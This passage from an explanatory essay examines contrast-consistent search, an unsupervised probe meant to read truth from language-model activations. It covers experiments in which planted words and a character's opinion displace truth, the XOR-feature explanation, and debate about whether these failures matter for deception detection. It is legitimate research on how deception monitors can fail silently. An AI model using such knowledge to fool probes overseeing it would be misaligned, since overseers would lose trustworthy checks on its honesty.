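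The replication found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues measured an average sentiment accuracy of 56% for CCS and 68% for PCA, compared with 85% for logistic regression. Alice's opinion left most of the CCS probes at chance on the sentiment, but only a few of them predicted her opinion instead, which the sentiment accuracy alone would not have shown. Her opinion often interfered in the other small models too, though less than in the original experiment. Canavan and colleagues later adapted the setup to maths problems, using Llama 3.1 8B and a character who agrees with a solution.

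Laurito and colleagues also recorded the models' own answers, which helps to check whether the probes follow Alice simply because the model is about to repeat her opinion. The prompt says that everyone copies her, but adding her opinion changed the models' accuracy only slightly in most cases. Accuracy went from 93% to 92% for Phi-3 and from 59% to 60% for Llama-3-8B, while Mistral-7B fell from 68% to 59%. Models that always copied a randomly chosen opinion would have scored about 50%. So at least for Phi-3, an opinion could be present in the text without controlling the answer. The comparison is uninformative for Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B, because they were at chance even without Alice's opinion.

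### Belief or matching words?

Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether the probes found the model's representation of what Alice believes. The probes may only detect whether the two sentiment labels in the text, each "positive" or "negative", match.

A probe would produce exactly the observed answers if it output 1 when the word after "I think it is" matched Alice's word, and 0 otherwise.

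| Alice's word | p(x⁺), text ends in "positive" | p(x⁻), text ends in "negative" | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 (match) | 0 (no match) | 1, "positive" |
| negative | 0 (no match) | 1 (match) | 0, "negative" |

The averaged answer always equals Alice's opinion, and the outputs for each pair add up to one, so the CCS loss is zero. Detecting a repeated word requires no model of Alice as a person. More reviews with the same prompt could not separate the two explanations, because both predict the same answer every time. The test with repeated opinions could not separate them either, since each extra sentence states her view in the same word and gives the answer more words to match. An opinion in different words, such as "Alice hated it", would be a better test.

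Even if the probe found a pair of matching words rather than a simulated belief, the experiment shows that CCS and the other methods can miss the truth when it is available, because a repeated word is still a feature other than truth. But the critics also predict that better unsupervised methods will still confuse a model's knowledge with the simulated beliefs of other people. The difference matters a good deal for that prediction, because a future method might easily learn to ignore repeated words, whereas a simulated belief would share many of the properties that make knowledge recognisable.

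### An Alice who will not say "company"

The remaining experiment avoids the problem of matching words because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The task is to choose the topic of a DBpedia text from two options, and the prompt begins with three worked examples. In the default version, Alice answers all three correctly. The modified version describes her as an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid saying "Company", and she is right about a rock album but wrong about an audio company and a drinks company. Each prompt then gives a new text, two possible topics, and the words "Alice says" with one of those topics.

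Like the absurd answers in the 2022 study's misleading prefix, these instructions are identical for every text, but they apply to only one topic. A probe that follows Alice should be right about albums, animals and films and wrong about companies, so her answers are a distractor that varies across the dataset even though the prompt does not.

Farquhar and colleagues made half of the texts about companies, drew the other half from the remaining thirteen topics, and scored the two halves separately. A probe that follows Alice perfectly would get 100% on the other topics and 0% on companies, or 50% overall. Truth-disambiguation could not have determined from a 50% score which way round to read the probe's answers, so they used only the texts about other topics for that step. Accuracy near zero on companies then indicates that a probe follows Alice.

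With the default prompt, Chinchilla's probes were accurate on both companies and the other topics. With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer about companies, while CCS still performed well on the other topics. A prompt that was merely confusing would have reduced accuracy on both. On a literal reading, the probes that gave Alice's answer were correct, because the text they classified was about what "Alice says", and she would have named the wrong topic.

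PCA and k-means mostly passed this test, remaining accurate on companies under the modified prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that both were still sensitive to the prompt, because the activations fell into four distinct clusters, which a detector could have divided either by the correct choice or by Alice's answer. The second division was available, but neither method used it, and that is weaker evidence of failure than a wrong answer would be. The CCS result is more serious, because someone who trained a single probe would have had nearly an even chance of getting Alice's answers instead of the correct ones.

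The effect did not appear in the other two models. On T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on the other topics and much better on companies, with both the default and the modified prompt. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probe had mostly learned to recognise whether a text was about a company, and could not tell the other thirteen topics apart. CCS also failed to find the truth here, but Alice's stated opinion was not the cause. Half the texts were about companies, which may have contributed by making that topic unusually prominent.

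T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on both halves with either prompt. Its most prominent division was by whether the first choice was correct, followed by whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues think this order was largely luck and suspect that a more insistent description of Alice's views might have reversed it, as repetition did for her stated opinion. They left that test to future work.

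Laurito and colleagues also could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on companies despite the anti-capitalist prompt, a few were near chance, and none came close to zero. PCA scored 100%. They think the most likely reason is size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's implied view more clearly. If they are right, the problem would be worse in more capable models. But the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

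The replication also contains some of the better evidence for unsupervised probes. Laurito and colleagues asked the three models for their own answers under the same prompts, and those answers had the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | Companies, default | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, default | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
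| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

All three models gave many more wrong answers about companies once the prompt described Alice's refusal. Llama-3-8B, with 17% accuracy, was clearly following her. Mistral-7B is harder to interpret because its accuracy also fell to 62% on topics that Alice answers correctly, which suggests that some of its errors came from confusion rather than from following her. Even so, Mistral-7B named the right topic for only 39% of the company texts, while PCA recovered it from the activations every time. Burns and colleagues had hoped to see this gap between a model's answers and its activations with their misleading prefix.

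## The case that the planted features were contrived, and the critics' answer

The obvious objection to these experiments is that real data doesn't contain features like the planted ones. Film reviews do not normally end in "Banana", and someone who wants to know what a model takes to be true would not first tell it that everyone copies Alice. If CCS fails only on text that experimenters have altered, the failures may matter little in ordinary use.

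The critics themselves state this complaint most clearly. Farquhar and colleagues concede that real data are unlikely to contain the two random words. They also call Alice's stated opinion "rather artificial", because they do not expect real datasets to have such a clear-cut feature in their wording. The team has also described the random-word change as heavy-handed, and Varma told Filan that CCS breaks on it "because we put some nonsense in there". When he presented the work in a short talk, he showed the two Alice experiments and left out the random words. He also said that the team had started out optimistic about the method, so they did not set out to discredit it.

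The method's defenders have said less. Burns's closest remark came in December 2022, a year before the critique, in reply to a reader who asked whether CCS might pick up a leftover trace of the appended answer word. Burns said that in practice the method seemed to work rather than find odd features of that kind. Farquhar and colleagues thank Burns and Nora Belrose for comments or conversations, but the acknowledgement doesn't show what either thought of the tests. Sam Marks, who according to Varma examined the random-word result in some detail, asked how a linear probe could produce it at all, which is a different question from whether the test was fair.

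Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues made the charge implicitly in 2026, when they called most of their own datasets "a significant realism improvement" over those in earlier stress tests of unsupervised methods. But they accept the earlier finding and admit that some of their own datasets are not very realistic either. The charge therefore comes mainly from the critics of contrast-consistent search, who conceded it themselves. The details of the experiments support a stronger case than the one they conceded.

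### Ideal conditions for a distractor

The planted feature was an ideal distractor. It took exactly two values, split the data in half, was unambiguous in every text, and was unrelated to the right answer.

The even split matters because PCA picks out the directions of greatest variance. Suppose a feature sorts the pair differences into two groups whose centres are a distance d apart. If a share r of the questions falls into one group, the feature contributes r(1 − r)d² to the variance along the line between the centres, which is largest when r is one half.

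| Share of questions with the feature | Variance compared with an even split | Distance needed to match an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 20% | 64% | 1.25 times |
| 5% | 19% | 2.3 times |
| 1% | 4% | 5.0 times |

To be as salient as "Banana" and "Shed", a quirk found in one text out of twenty would have to move the activations more than twice as far. Many accidental quirks of real data probably split the texts this unevenly. The confidence term in CCS seems to bias it towards high-variance features in a similar way, although CCS does not maximise variance directly.

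However, truth had the same advantage, because the experimenters balanced the correct answers too. In many proposed uses, the answers would be lopsided. Canavan and colleagues give the example of finding malicious code, where most available examples are likely to be benign. If 1% of the programs are malicious, the last row of the table applies to the truth, and a fairly weak distractor could outweigh it. More realistic data would therefore put both the truth and the distractor at a disadvantage, and it is hard to say in advance which would be affected more.

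The planted opinion also had no connection with the right answer, which made the damage look as bad as possible. Alice's opinion is random, so it agrees with the truth only half the time, whereas a real expert on film reviews would be right far more often. A probe that followed the expert might score 95%, and a user might be happy with that.

But a distractor that usually agrees with the truth is also much harder to catch. Suppose a user has twenty questions with known answers and trusts any probe that gets at least fifteen right. A probe that follows a random opinion would pass about 2% of the time, or 4% if the user may reverse its answers. A probe that follows a real expert would pass almost every time, and it would be wrong exactly where the expert was wrong. Human belief is even harder to catch, because it agrees with the labels on every question that people have labelled. The critics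 see no evidence that CCS has ever recovered a model's own knowledge, rather than the views of some simulated person who usually agrees with human raters. An opinion that varies independently of the truth is artificial, but it lets an experimenter tell whether a probe is following the opinion or the truth.

The cleanness of the planted feature is harder to defend. A member of the DeepMind team acknowledged in discussion that a distractor needs to be clean, since PCA may otherwise pick up other sources of variation. He was talking about plots of the activations, but the same applies when PCA serves as the classifier. Features such as formality and sarcasm vary by degree, whereas a text either ends in "Shed" or doesn't. The planted tests therefore give little idea of how likely the method is to pick up a graded feature instead of truth.

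### Prompts and models that invite failure

A defender can also point out that the methods did well with Chinchilla on film reviews before anyone altered the prompt, which suggests that users should write a plain prompt and leave Alice out. Farquhar and colleagues answer that there is no principled way to decide which prompt is plain. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their default prompt gave poor accuracy even without a planted feature.

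The wording of the Alice prompt is easier to criticize. It introduces her as an expert with whom everyone agrees, and Varma acknowledged to Filan that many of the team's prompts nudge the model towards a false completion. Filan asked how much of the effect came from describing Alice as an expert. Varma had no figure, and the published experiments do not include a version that gives her opinion without that description.

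Burns had expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, because it would seldom be useful to work out whether Bill Gates, for example, would believe a given statement. He had made an exception for prompts that explicitly raise the question of what Gates would think. The prompts in the stated-opinion experiment raise much the same question about Alice, so the result is compatible with his prediction about ordinary text.

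Varma answered that CCS was supposed to recover the truth even when a model's outputs were misleading, so a prompt that misleads the model is a fair test of it. Burns and colleagues had used such a prompt themselves. To show that CCS was robust, they put absurd answers before each question, and these are no more natural than Alice. Anyone who dismisses her as contrived should also dismiss this misleading prefix, which was the main evidence in 2022 that CCS could do better than a model that was answering wrongly. Text that pulls a model away from the truth is also part of the original problem, in which somebody has doctored the vault's camera to fool the people watching.

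The choice of model is a further weakness. Chinchilla is a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Varma called it fairly weak and said that such a model will not ignore random things in its prompt. Some text on the internet looks normal until a stray word appears, and then keeps repeating that word. A base model has learned to expect this, so after "Banana" it may, as he put it, start thinking about bananas instead of the review. He expected instruction-tuned models to be harder to distract, and the greater resistance of T5-FLAN-XXL is consistent with this.

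One forum reader went further and argued that a base model has no knowledge of its own to discover, because it only imitates the people who wrote its training data. Another replied with a story about a mother who bakes cookies. The father eats them all, but the children don't know this and go to the kitchen to get some. To continue the story correctly, the model has to predict that the children will find nothing, although they all expect cookies. Keeping track of what is true is therefore useful even to a model that only imitates. This reply seems right, and it means that a base model is a reasonable place to look for a representation of truth, but it does not make Chinchilla a good stand-in for the assistants and agents that people want to monitor. The critics said that they had chosen Chinchilla for technical and organisational reasons, and acknowledged that the lack of models trained to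 act as agents was a significant limitation. They expected to find simulated opinions in such models too, but had not tested this.

The defence would also be stronger if the effect had faded steadily as the distractors became more natural, but that happened only partly. Alice's stated opinion is closer to ordinary text than a random word, yet it displaced the truth more consistently on Chinchilla. But the anti-capitalist Alice, the most natural distractor of the three, did the least damage to unsupervised methods.

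### The probe that a user would have kept

The critics reported every seed, while the original recipe kept only the lowest-loss run out of ten. A defender could therefore say that the critics were counting failures the original recipe would have thrown away.

Whether selecting the probe with the lowest loss would have helped depends on which kind of probe tends to have the lower loss. Suppose half of all runs end in a probe that follows the truth and half in one that follows the distractor. The chance that ten runs produce only one kind is 2 in 1,024, so the user nearly always has both to choose from. Selection then makes CCS almost perfectly reliable if the truth-following probes have even a slightly lower loss, and makes it fail almost every time if the distractor-following probes do.

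The theorems do not imply that a probe will find truth rather than another feature. In practice, a probe's loss comes closest to zero when its feature separates the texts by a wide margin, with no ambiguous cases. Filan asked Varma which probes had done better in the random-word experiment. Varma thought the probes with lower loss had found the distractor, and said that it was more separable than sentiment in the plots. Filan suggested that it may be easier to tell whether a text ends in "Banana" than whether a review is favourable.

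This is a good answer for the planted words, though it relies on Varma's recollection rather than published losses. It also depends on how clean the planted words are, which is what makes them artificial. With a vaguer distractor, the truth might be easier to separate, and keeping the run with the lowest loss could then help.

### Patterns that a user would not notice

The critics accept that nobody trying to detect deception would add random words to the data. Their main reply is that data can contain distractors without anyone knowing. For example, the questions in a set might all happen to begin with either "What" or "Why", and few people would think to check. The critics add that the people asking may themselves be confused. Suppose someone wants to know whether programs are "safe", without noticing that the word covers both programs that never crash and programs that never leak data.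 A probe might identify the programs that never crash when the user cares about leaks. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the problem, because the inspectors share the confusion.

An experimenter who plants a word can check whether each probe tracks it, but a user has no known answer to check a probe against. Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failure. Their example is a probe meant to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. By assumption, no labelled examples of such conduct exist, so an inadequate probe could go undetected until it failed catastrophically.

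The ordinary benchmarks may also be contrived, but in the method's favour. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets often have balanced answers, contain only questions with a definite answer, and lack any feature more salient than truth. Real data need not have these properties. If that is right, the good results on default prompts also come from favourable conditions, so we can't treat them as a neutral baseline that the planted features distort.

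The reply about unnoticed patterns can be made against any result, so it needs actual cases to support it, and in 2023 the critics did not have a convincing one. Varma told Filan that they had tried many other experiments in search of more interesting failures. They mostly got probes that followed neither the truth nor any distractor they could identify, even after looking through the examples each probe grouped together.

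In one of these attempts, the team assembled statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped CCS would report what people with that stance would believe, but the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. The team called this disappointing and became less confident in their original hypothesis, although most of them still gave it a 90–95% chance of being correct, and one gave it 75%. Since this was the closest they came to testing a natural distractor, the result supports the charge of contrivance more than any detail of the "Banana" prompt does. It doesn't count in favor of CCS either, because the probes did not find the truth. Tests on data that already contained rival features, such as political leaning, came later.

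### Nonsense words and other people's beliefs

Filan suggested to Varma that the experiments had exposed two separate problems. With "Banana" and "Shed", the probe tracks the wrong proposition, which is whether the answer matches the planted word, not the review. With a politically charged statement, it may track the right proposition but reflect somebody else's belief about it rather than the model's. If these problems are separate, a defender can dismiss the random-word results as a curiosity and ask for better evidence about beliefs.

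Varma placed both on a spectrum of what he called entanglements, rather than drawing a strong division between them. In an entanglement, the model combines the answer at the end of a text with something that came earlier. The combination may reflect whether the answer fits the content of the review, fits some character's belief, or goes with a particular word. He expected more powerful models to keep producing strange combinations, some of which would be useful for predicting text but would not correspond to any character's beliefs.

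The theorems partly support Varma, because all of these combinations can satisfy the CCS loss equally well. But sharing a mechanism does not make them equally frequent. Varma expected instruction tuning to make models harder to distract with stray words. He also expected more powerful models to simulate more people whose beliefs matter for predicting the next word. Failures like those with "Banana" could therefore become rarer while failures involving simulated beliefs become more common, so the rate of one would be a poor estimate of the other. The stated-opinion experiment does not firmly link the two kinds of failure, because its probes may only have checked whether Alice's word matched the answer.

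### Possible, common and expected failure

Much of the disagreement over whether the planted features were contrived comes from treating three claims as one: that CCS can fail, that it often fails, and that it will fail at what people want to use it for.

Planted features are good evidence that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can fail, even if they are unrealistic. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a probe with a low CCS loss must have found knowledge. Similarly, a laboratory that suspects a thermometer of responding to air pressure would test it in a pressure chamber, even though nobody needs to know the chamber's temperature.

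But Burns and colleagues had claimed only that rival features were probably few, and a handful of counterexamples cannot show that there are many. Burns had also said outright that the 2022 results did not show that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say. The experiments do support the view that CCS depends on truth being salient, and Burns later accepted a related limit. Wen and colleagues, who include Burns and Marks, state that their newer algorithm cannot elicit a skill that is not salient to the model. For example, if a user happened to prefer poems about the sun, the algorithm would do no better than chance at picking them out.

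How often CCS fails is a different matter. Leaving aside failures that involve no rival feature,

P(truth displaced) = P(strong rival present) × P(truth displaced, given a strong rival)

Planting a feature guarantees that the dataset contains a strong rival, so the experiments measure only how often the method finds the rival when one is present. That rate was high for Alice's opinion on Chinchilla and noticeably lower for random words on DBpedia. But even if the method always found the rival, the overall failure rate would be 1% if one dataset in a hundred contained a strong one, and 50% if half of them did. Experiments with planted features can't help to choose between these figures, because that requires a sample of the data that people actually work with.

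A low failure rate on film reviews also would not settle how well the method would work in its intended use, on questions that people cannot answer. Burns and his critics agree that a capable model will probably represent what people would believe. A strong rival to the truth may therefore be present in nearly every case that matters, however rare such rivals are in existing datasets. The Alice experiment cannot show whether that rival would be more salient than the truth in such a model.

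The critics also argue that the burden of proof lies with the method's supporters, since nobody has shown why a linear probe should find knowledge rather than one of many similar features. This standard is reasonable when the probe is meant as a safety check and its user cannot verify the answers, but it is too strict for a research tool, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Five of the six critics estimated a probability above 95% that CCS will not directly help to implement an alignment strategy, and 70% for the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. They had spent a lot of time trying to turn CCS into a working deception detector, and their estimates seem to be based more on that experience and the theoretical argument than on any planted word.

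## How a planted word survives the normalisation step

Whether the "Banana" result was an anomaly depends partly on how it was possible. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same planted word, and the CCS loss penalises a probe that gives both halves the same output. Sam Marks (2024) recalled in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that some of the critics' results had seemed impossible to him for this reason.

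Suppose a probe outputs 1 for every text that ends in "Banana" and 0 for every text that ends in "Shed". For a "Banana" review, both of its outputs are 1, so they add up to two instead of one. Its symmetrical loss is 1 on every pair, four times that of a probe that always outputs 0.5. It also would not identify the planted word, because averaging p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁻) gives 0.5 for both words. Yet some of the critics' CCS probes identified the word every time.

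Rohin Shah, one of the critics, replied that those probes had learned a combination of the planted word and the answer word. He described it as an XOR feature, which holds when exactly one of two properties holds, in this case "ends in Banana" and "says positive". A probe can give a low output when exactly one of them holds and a high output when both or neither do.

| Planted word | "Banana" detector: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Averaged answer | Combination detector: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Averaged answer |
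|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The combination detector has zero loss, and its averaged answer always matches the planted word. It is the probe from Theorem 1, with the planted word as the arbitrary feature h.

A linear probe cannot form this combination by itself. It adds up weighted evidence, so if "Banana" raises its score after "positive", it must raise the score equally after "negative". Given only the two separate properties, a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. The model must already have computed the combination and stored it along its own direction, which Marks found hard to believe.

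### Four directions

A small model of the activations shows what the normalisation step removes and what it leaves. Let t be +1 if the text says "positive" and −1 if it says "negative". Let d be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one. Suppose that the activation is

φ = a·t·u₁ + b·d·u₂ + c·t·d·u₃ + e·t·s·u₄

where u₁ to u₄ are perpendicular directions of length one, and a, b, c and e are the strengths of the four features. With this coding, an XOR becomes a product. The product t·d is −1 when exactly one of "says positive" and "ends in Banana" holds, and +1 otherwise. The product t·s is +1 when the answer fits the review, so it represents truth.

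Half the reviews are favourable, half end in "Banana", and the two properties are independent. Among the x⁺ texts, t is always +1 while d and s average zero, so μ⁺ = a·u₁. In the same way, μ⁻ = −a·u₁. Subtracting each average from its own group leaves

φ̃(x⁺) = b·d·u₂ + c·d·u₃ + e·s·u₄

φ̃(x⁻) = b·d·u₂ − c·d·u₃ − e·s·u₄

The answer word's own direction has gone. The planted word's own direction, u₂, is still there but has the same sign in both halves, so it disappears from the pair difference:

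φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = 2c·d·u₃ + 2e·s·u₄

The planted word and sentiment both survive because the model combined each of them with the answer word. The variance is 4c² along u₃ and 4e² along u₄, so PCA picks the planted word whenever |c| > |e|.

| Strengths | Variance from planted word | Variance from sentiment | PCA finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, e = 1 | 16 | 4 | the planted word |
| c = 0.5, e = 1 | 1 | 4 | sentiment |

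In the first case, the pair differences lie at (±4, ±2). They form two distant groups, one for each word, and a smaller gap divides each group by sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues found much the same arrangement in Chinchilla's activations for film reviews. The second case resembles their DBpedia result.

CCS has a similar preference. A probe with a weight of 1 along u₃ and no constant outputs σ(c·d) and σ(−c·d), which always add up to one, so only the confidence term of the loss remains. That term is about 0.014 for a feature of strength 2, 0.072 for strength 1 and 0.143 for strength 0.5. For a given size of weight, the stronger feature has the lower loss. If the weights can grow without limit, though, the loss approaches zero for both features, and which one the probe learns may then depend on where training starts.

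The result does not depend on the strength b. A planted word could dominate the activations without harming these methods, as long as the model did not combine it with the answer. Salience here therefore means something narrower than how strongly the model represents an odd word.

This calculation only subtracts the mean. If we also divided each of the four coordinates by its spread, the planted word and sentiment would have equal variance, and PCA would not favour either. In real activations, each recorded number mixes many features, so rescaling the numbers one by one does not generally make the features equally strong.

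### Truth is a combination too

Repairing the normalisation step by removing every combination that involves the answer word would also remove the truth, which enters the calculation as one such combination, t·s. Shah made this point to Marks, and Varma made it to Filan. Even without a distractor, the model has to compute something that depends on both the review and the claim that follows about it.

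Dropping the normalisation step would not solve the problem either. Shah expected that, without it, nearly all the team's CCS probes would have detected the answer word. Canavan and colleagues still normalised their contrast pairs in 2026.

Laurito and colleagues derived a more general version of the result, in which another term also survives normalisation. This term combines the planted word with truth, and in the four-direction model it would be an extra term in t·s·d. It averages zero in each group, so subtracting the group mean doesn't remove it, and it contributes s·d to the pair difference. A probe that tracked it would be right about every "Banana" review and wrong about every "Shed" review, or the reverse, so it would score 50% on both sentiment and the planted word. Some of the CCS probes that seemed to find neither feature could have been tracking this term. Scoring the reviews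 with each planted word separately would be an easy way to test this.

### Marks tries to prove Shah wrong

All of this assumes that models store each such combination along its own direction. Shah had said that his team's plots of the activations showed this, but the plots were not in the paper, and he could not remember whether they came from the "Banana" experiment or another. He also guessed that the pattern was common in language models, but called this speculation. Marks thought the general claim was "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments in January 2024 to try to refute it.

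Marks used Llama-2-13B and two sets of 1,500 short statements about cities, one of plain statements, such as that Bangkok is in Thailand, and one of their negations. He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. Each text had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with "Alice:", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He chose the first two because he could see no reason for a model to combine them, since nothing about a city depends on whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in the text.

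Marks then trained supervised linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements. The probes had to be tested on the remaining 20% because they could have memorised the 2,400 training examples. They also had to score above 75%, because a probe that detects "Alice or not" is wrong about an XOR only when both properties hold, which is a quarter of the cases.

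The probes for XOR features were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he examined. He also subtracted the averages of the negated and plain statements separately, just as CCS does with the two halves of its contrast pairs. After this, a linear probe could no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but it could still recover the XOR of "Alice" and "not". This experiment reproduces the step in Shah's explanation that had seemed least likely. Moving the names to the end of the statement and reading the activations there gave similar results. So did random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", which is close to the critics' set-up.

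Marks conceded, "Rohin was right and I was wrong." He added in a footnote that Shah had claimed only that models represent the XOR of features in this case and probably in others, not for every pair of features.

The finding also suggests that some of CCS's successes may not have come from detecting truth. Marks had long doubted that the small models in the 2022 study understood their convoluted prompts. But such a model might combine the presence of "great" in a review with the presence of "positive" at the end of the prompt. That combination is a good guide to whether the answer is right, and a linear probe could do quite well by adding up several such combinations. The mechanism that lets "Banana" survive normalisation could then also preserve this crude substitute for truth, which would go unnoticed on film reviews.

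At least one attempt to replicate Marks's results partly failed. Another researcher tested an internal model on a random sample of 100,000 Amazon reviews, with "Alice" or "Bob" placed before each one. Probes identified the name and the sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%, depending on the layer, which is no better than Marks's baseline. The researcher had low confidence in the result and used a different model and data, so it doesn't overturn Marks's experiments. But it suggests that we shouldn't expect a clean XOR direction for every pair of features in every model.

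### Useful computation or by-product

If a model represents two properties separately, later layers can use a linear rule to compute fourteen of the sixteen possible yes-or-no functions of them, all except the XOR and its opposite. Adding a direction for the XOR makes all sixteen available, and Shah proposed that this is useful enough for training to encourage it. For example, a model may need to combine other properties with "not" to handle negation.

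This explanation works less well for "true" and "banana", whose combination seems useless. Marks thought a model would have to compute many combinations indiscriminately, before determining which ones were useful. A forum reader found this plausible for the early layers, since they have to produce inputs for later layers before the model has determined what the task requires.

The alternative is that XOR features arise as a by-product. Marks put most weight on a version of this. If a model has a reason to detect that two properties occur together, as with the first name Michael and the surname Jordan, then the XOR comes almost free. With each property coded as 0 or 1,

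A XOR B = A + B − 2·(A AND B)

so a linear probe can assemble it from the two properties and their conjunction. No one expects a model to have a special detector for "Alice" together with "not". But it may have many features that are loosely related to that pair, and a probe could pool them. Marks admitted that near-perfect accuracy would be surprising on this account, because the pooled signals would have to be either very numerous or very clean.

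*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how training can produce something of this kind. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with only three inputs active at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons in its standard configuration for 4,950 pairs, and it did not give each pair its own neurons. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four classes, A, B1, B2 and C, according to whether they responded positively or negatively to each input. The table gives his approximate activations for each class, ignoring interference from other inputs. The last column is a readout calculated from these figures.

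| Input 1 | Input 2 | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | XOR: 6⅔(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody trained this network to compute XORs, but a suitable weighting of the same neurons gives one. That weighting's largest coefficient is about 13, compared with 4 for the AND or for reading off a single input. Newgas inferred that ordinary probes would still tend to learn plain features, because training favours small weights. That is somewhat reassuring for supervised probes but less so for CCS, because once the normalisation step and the contrast pairs have cancelled the plain features, only combinations with the answer word remain.

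A still simpler account needs no detectors at all. Suppose that "Banana" moves the activations by a vector v₊ after "positive" and by v₋ after "negative", and that "Shed" does the opposite in each case. The effect of the planted word is then

d·(v₊ + v₋)/2 + t·d·(v₊ − v₋)/2

The second term is an XOR direction, and it vanishes only if the word has exactly the same effect after both answers. One commenter suggested that the effects could differ if the same attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between words) help to compute two features, because each feature would then come out slightly differently when the other is present. On this view, an XOR direction is not surprising, but we would expect it to be weak.

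If Marks's control experiment is a fair test, the network's size alone cannot explain the by-product. He shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B within each parameter, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a given word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. But they could not detect the XOR of the two better than the 75% baseline. Varma later told Filan that a randomly initialised network might plausibly contain the "Banana" combination. His team hadn't checked, and Marks's result is evidence against it.

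Some accuracies in this control were well below 50%, which alarmed several readers. Marks traced them to how he had split a small, balanced dataset. If statements about India happened to be true more often in the training part, they had to be false more often in the test part. He repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts as a check. Evidence from other networks is mixed. In Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, another group beat the baseline only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training. Fabien Roger found that random networks could produce XOR features only if their inputs contained many copies of each property. Language models do store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

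The explanations are compatible, and Shah expected both usefulness and accident to contribute. In the dispute about CCS, the cause matters mainly because it affects how strong such features are likely to be.

### How strong these features usually are

Marks's plots suggest that XOR features are often weak. "Not" lay along the direction of greatest variance in his data and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. A probe trained with labels can have perfect accuracy on a clean feature that accounts for very little of the variance, whereas PCA uses no labels and finds the directions of greatest variance.

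The success of ordinary probes on new data also suggests that models represent the XOR more weakly than truth. Suppose a model represents truth with strength g and the XOR of truth and "Alice" with strength c. In training data where every statement begins with "Alice:", the two features always agree, and a simple probe weights each in proportion to its strength. The probe's score for a true statement is g² + c². When the speaker changes to Bob, the XOR reverses and the score becomes g² − c². If the two features were equally strong, the probe would do no better than chance. If g = 2 and c = 1, the score falls only from 5 to 3, and the probe still gets every answer right.

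In Marks's experiments, probes for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but those trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. So truth seems to combine more strongly with "not", which affects whether a sentence is true, than with the speaker's name, which doesn't. This fits Shah's idea that combinations are stronger when they are useful, although a probe can fail on negated statements for other reasons.

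A model can also hold only a limited number of combinations. XORs can involve three, four or more properties, and the number of possible XORs doubles with each property added. Another commenter proved that making all of them readable by linear probes takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions for n properties. The 5,120 dimensions of Llama-2-13B would be enough for about 24 properties, and a language model surely represents far more than that. Shah thought it likely that models mostly stop at XORs of two properties.

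None of this guarantees that truth will be stronger than the distractors in the comparison CCS makes. Marks's plots compare an XOR feature with plain features such as "not", whereas CCS compares one combination with another, c with e, in the normalised pair differences. Truth can also be weak in those differences, so even a weak distractor may be stronger. This happened in Chinchilla with random words planted in film reviews, but the experimenters read the activations at the planted word itself, where its combinations are probably strongest.

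The "Banana" result is therefore an extreme example of a feature combined with the answer word. Such combinations are common enough that the normalisation step can't be trusted to leave only truth, but their existence isn't evidence that CCS usually finds them instead. Marks told Shah that he would feel better about CCS if the odder combinations didn't matter in practice, because a limited set of truth-like features might be manageable but arbitrary combinations would not be. Shah didn't expect the odder ones to be very salient. He was more concerned about features like "true according to Alice", which are useful for a model to track.

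## Whether features that nobody planted also displace truth

Testing whether rival features displace truth in ordinary use requires text without an added distractor. Farquhar and colleagues ran one such experiment with the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. For each question, they picked a true or false answer at random and asked whether it was true. They formed the contrast pair by ending one copy of the prompt with "True" and the other with "False". They varied only the instructions at the top of the prompt.

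### Three prompts for the same questions

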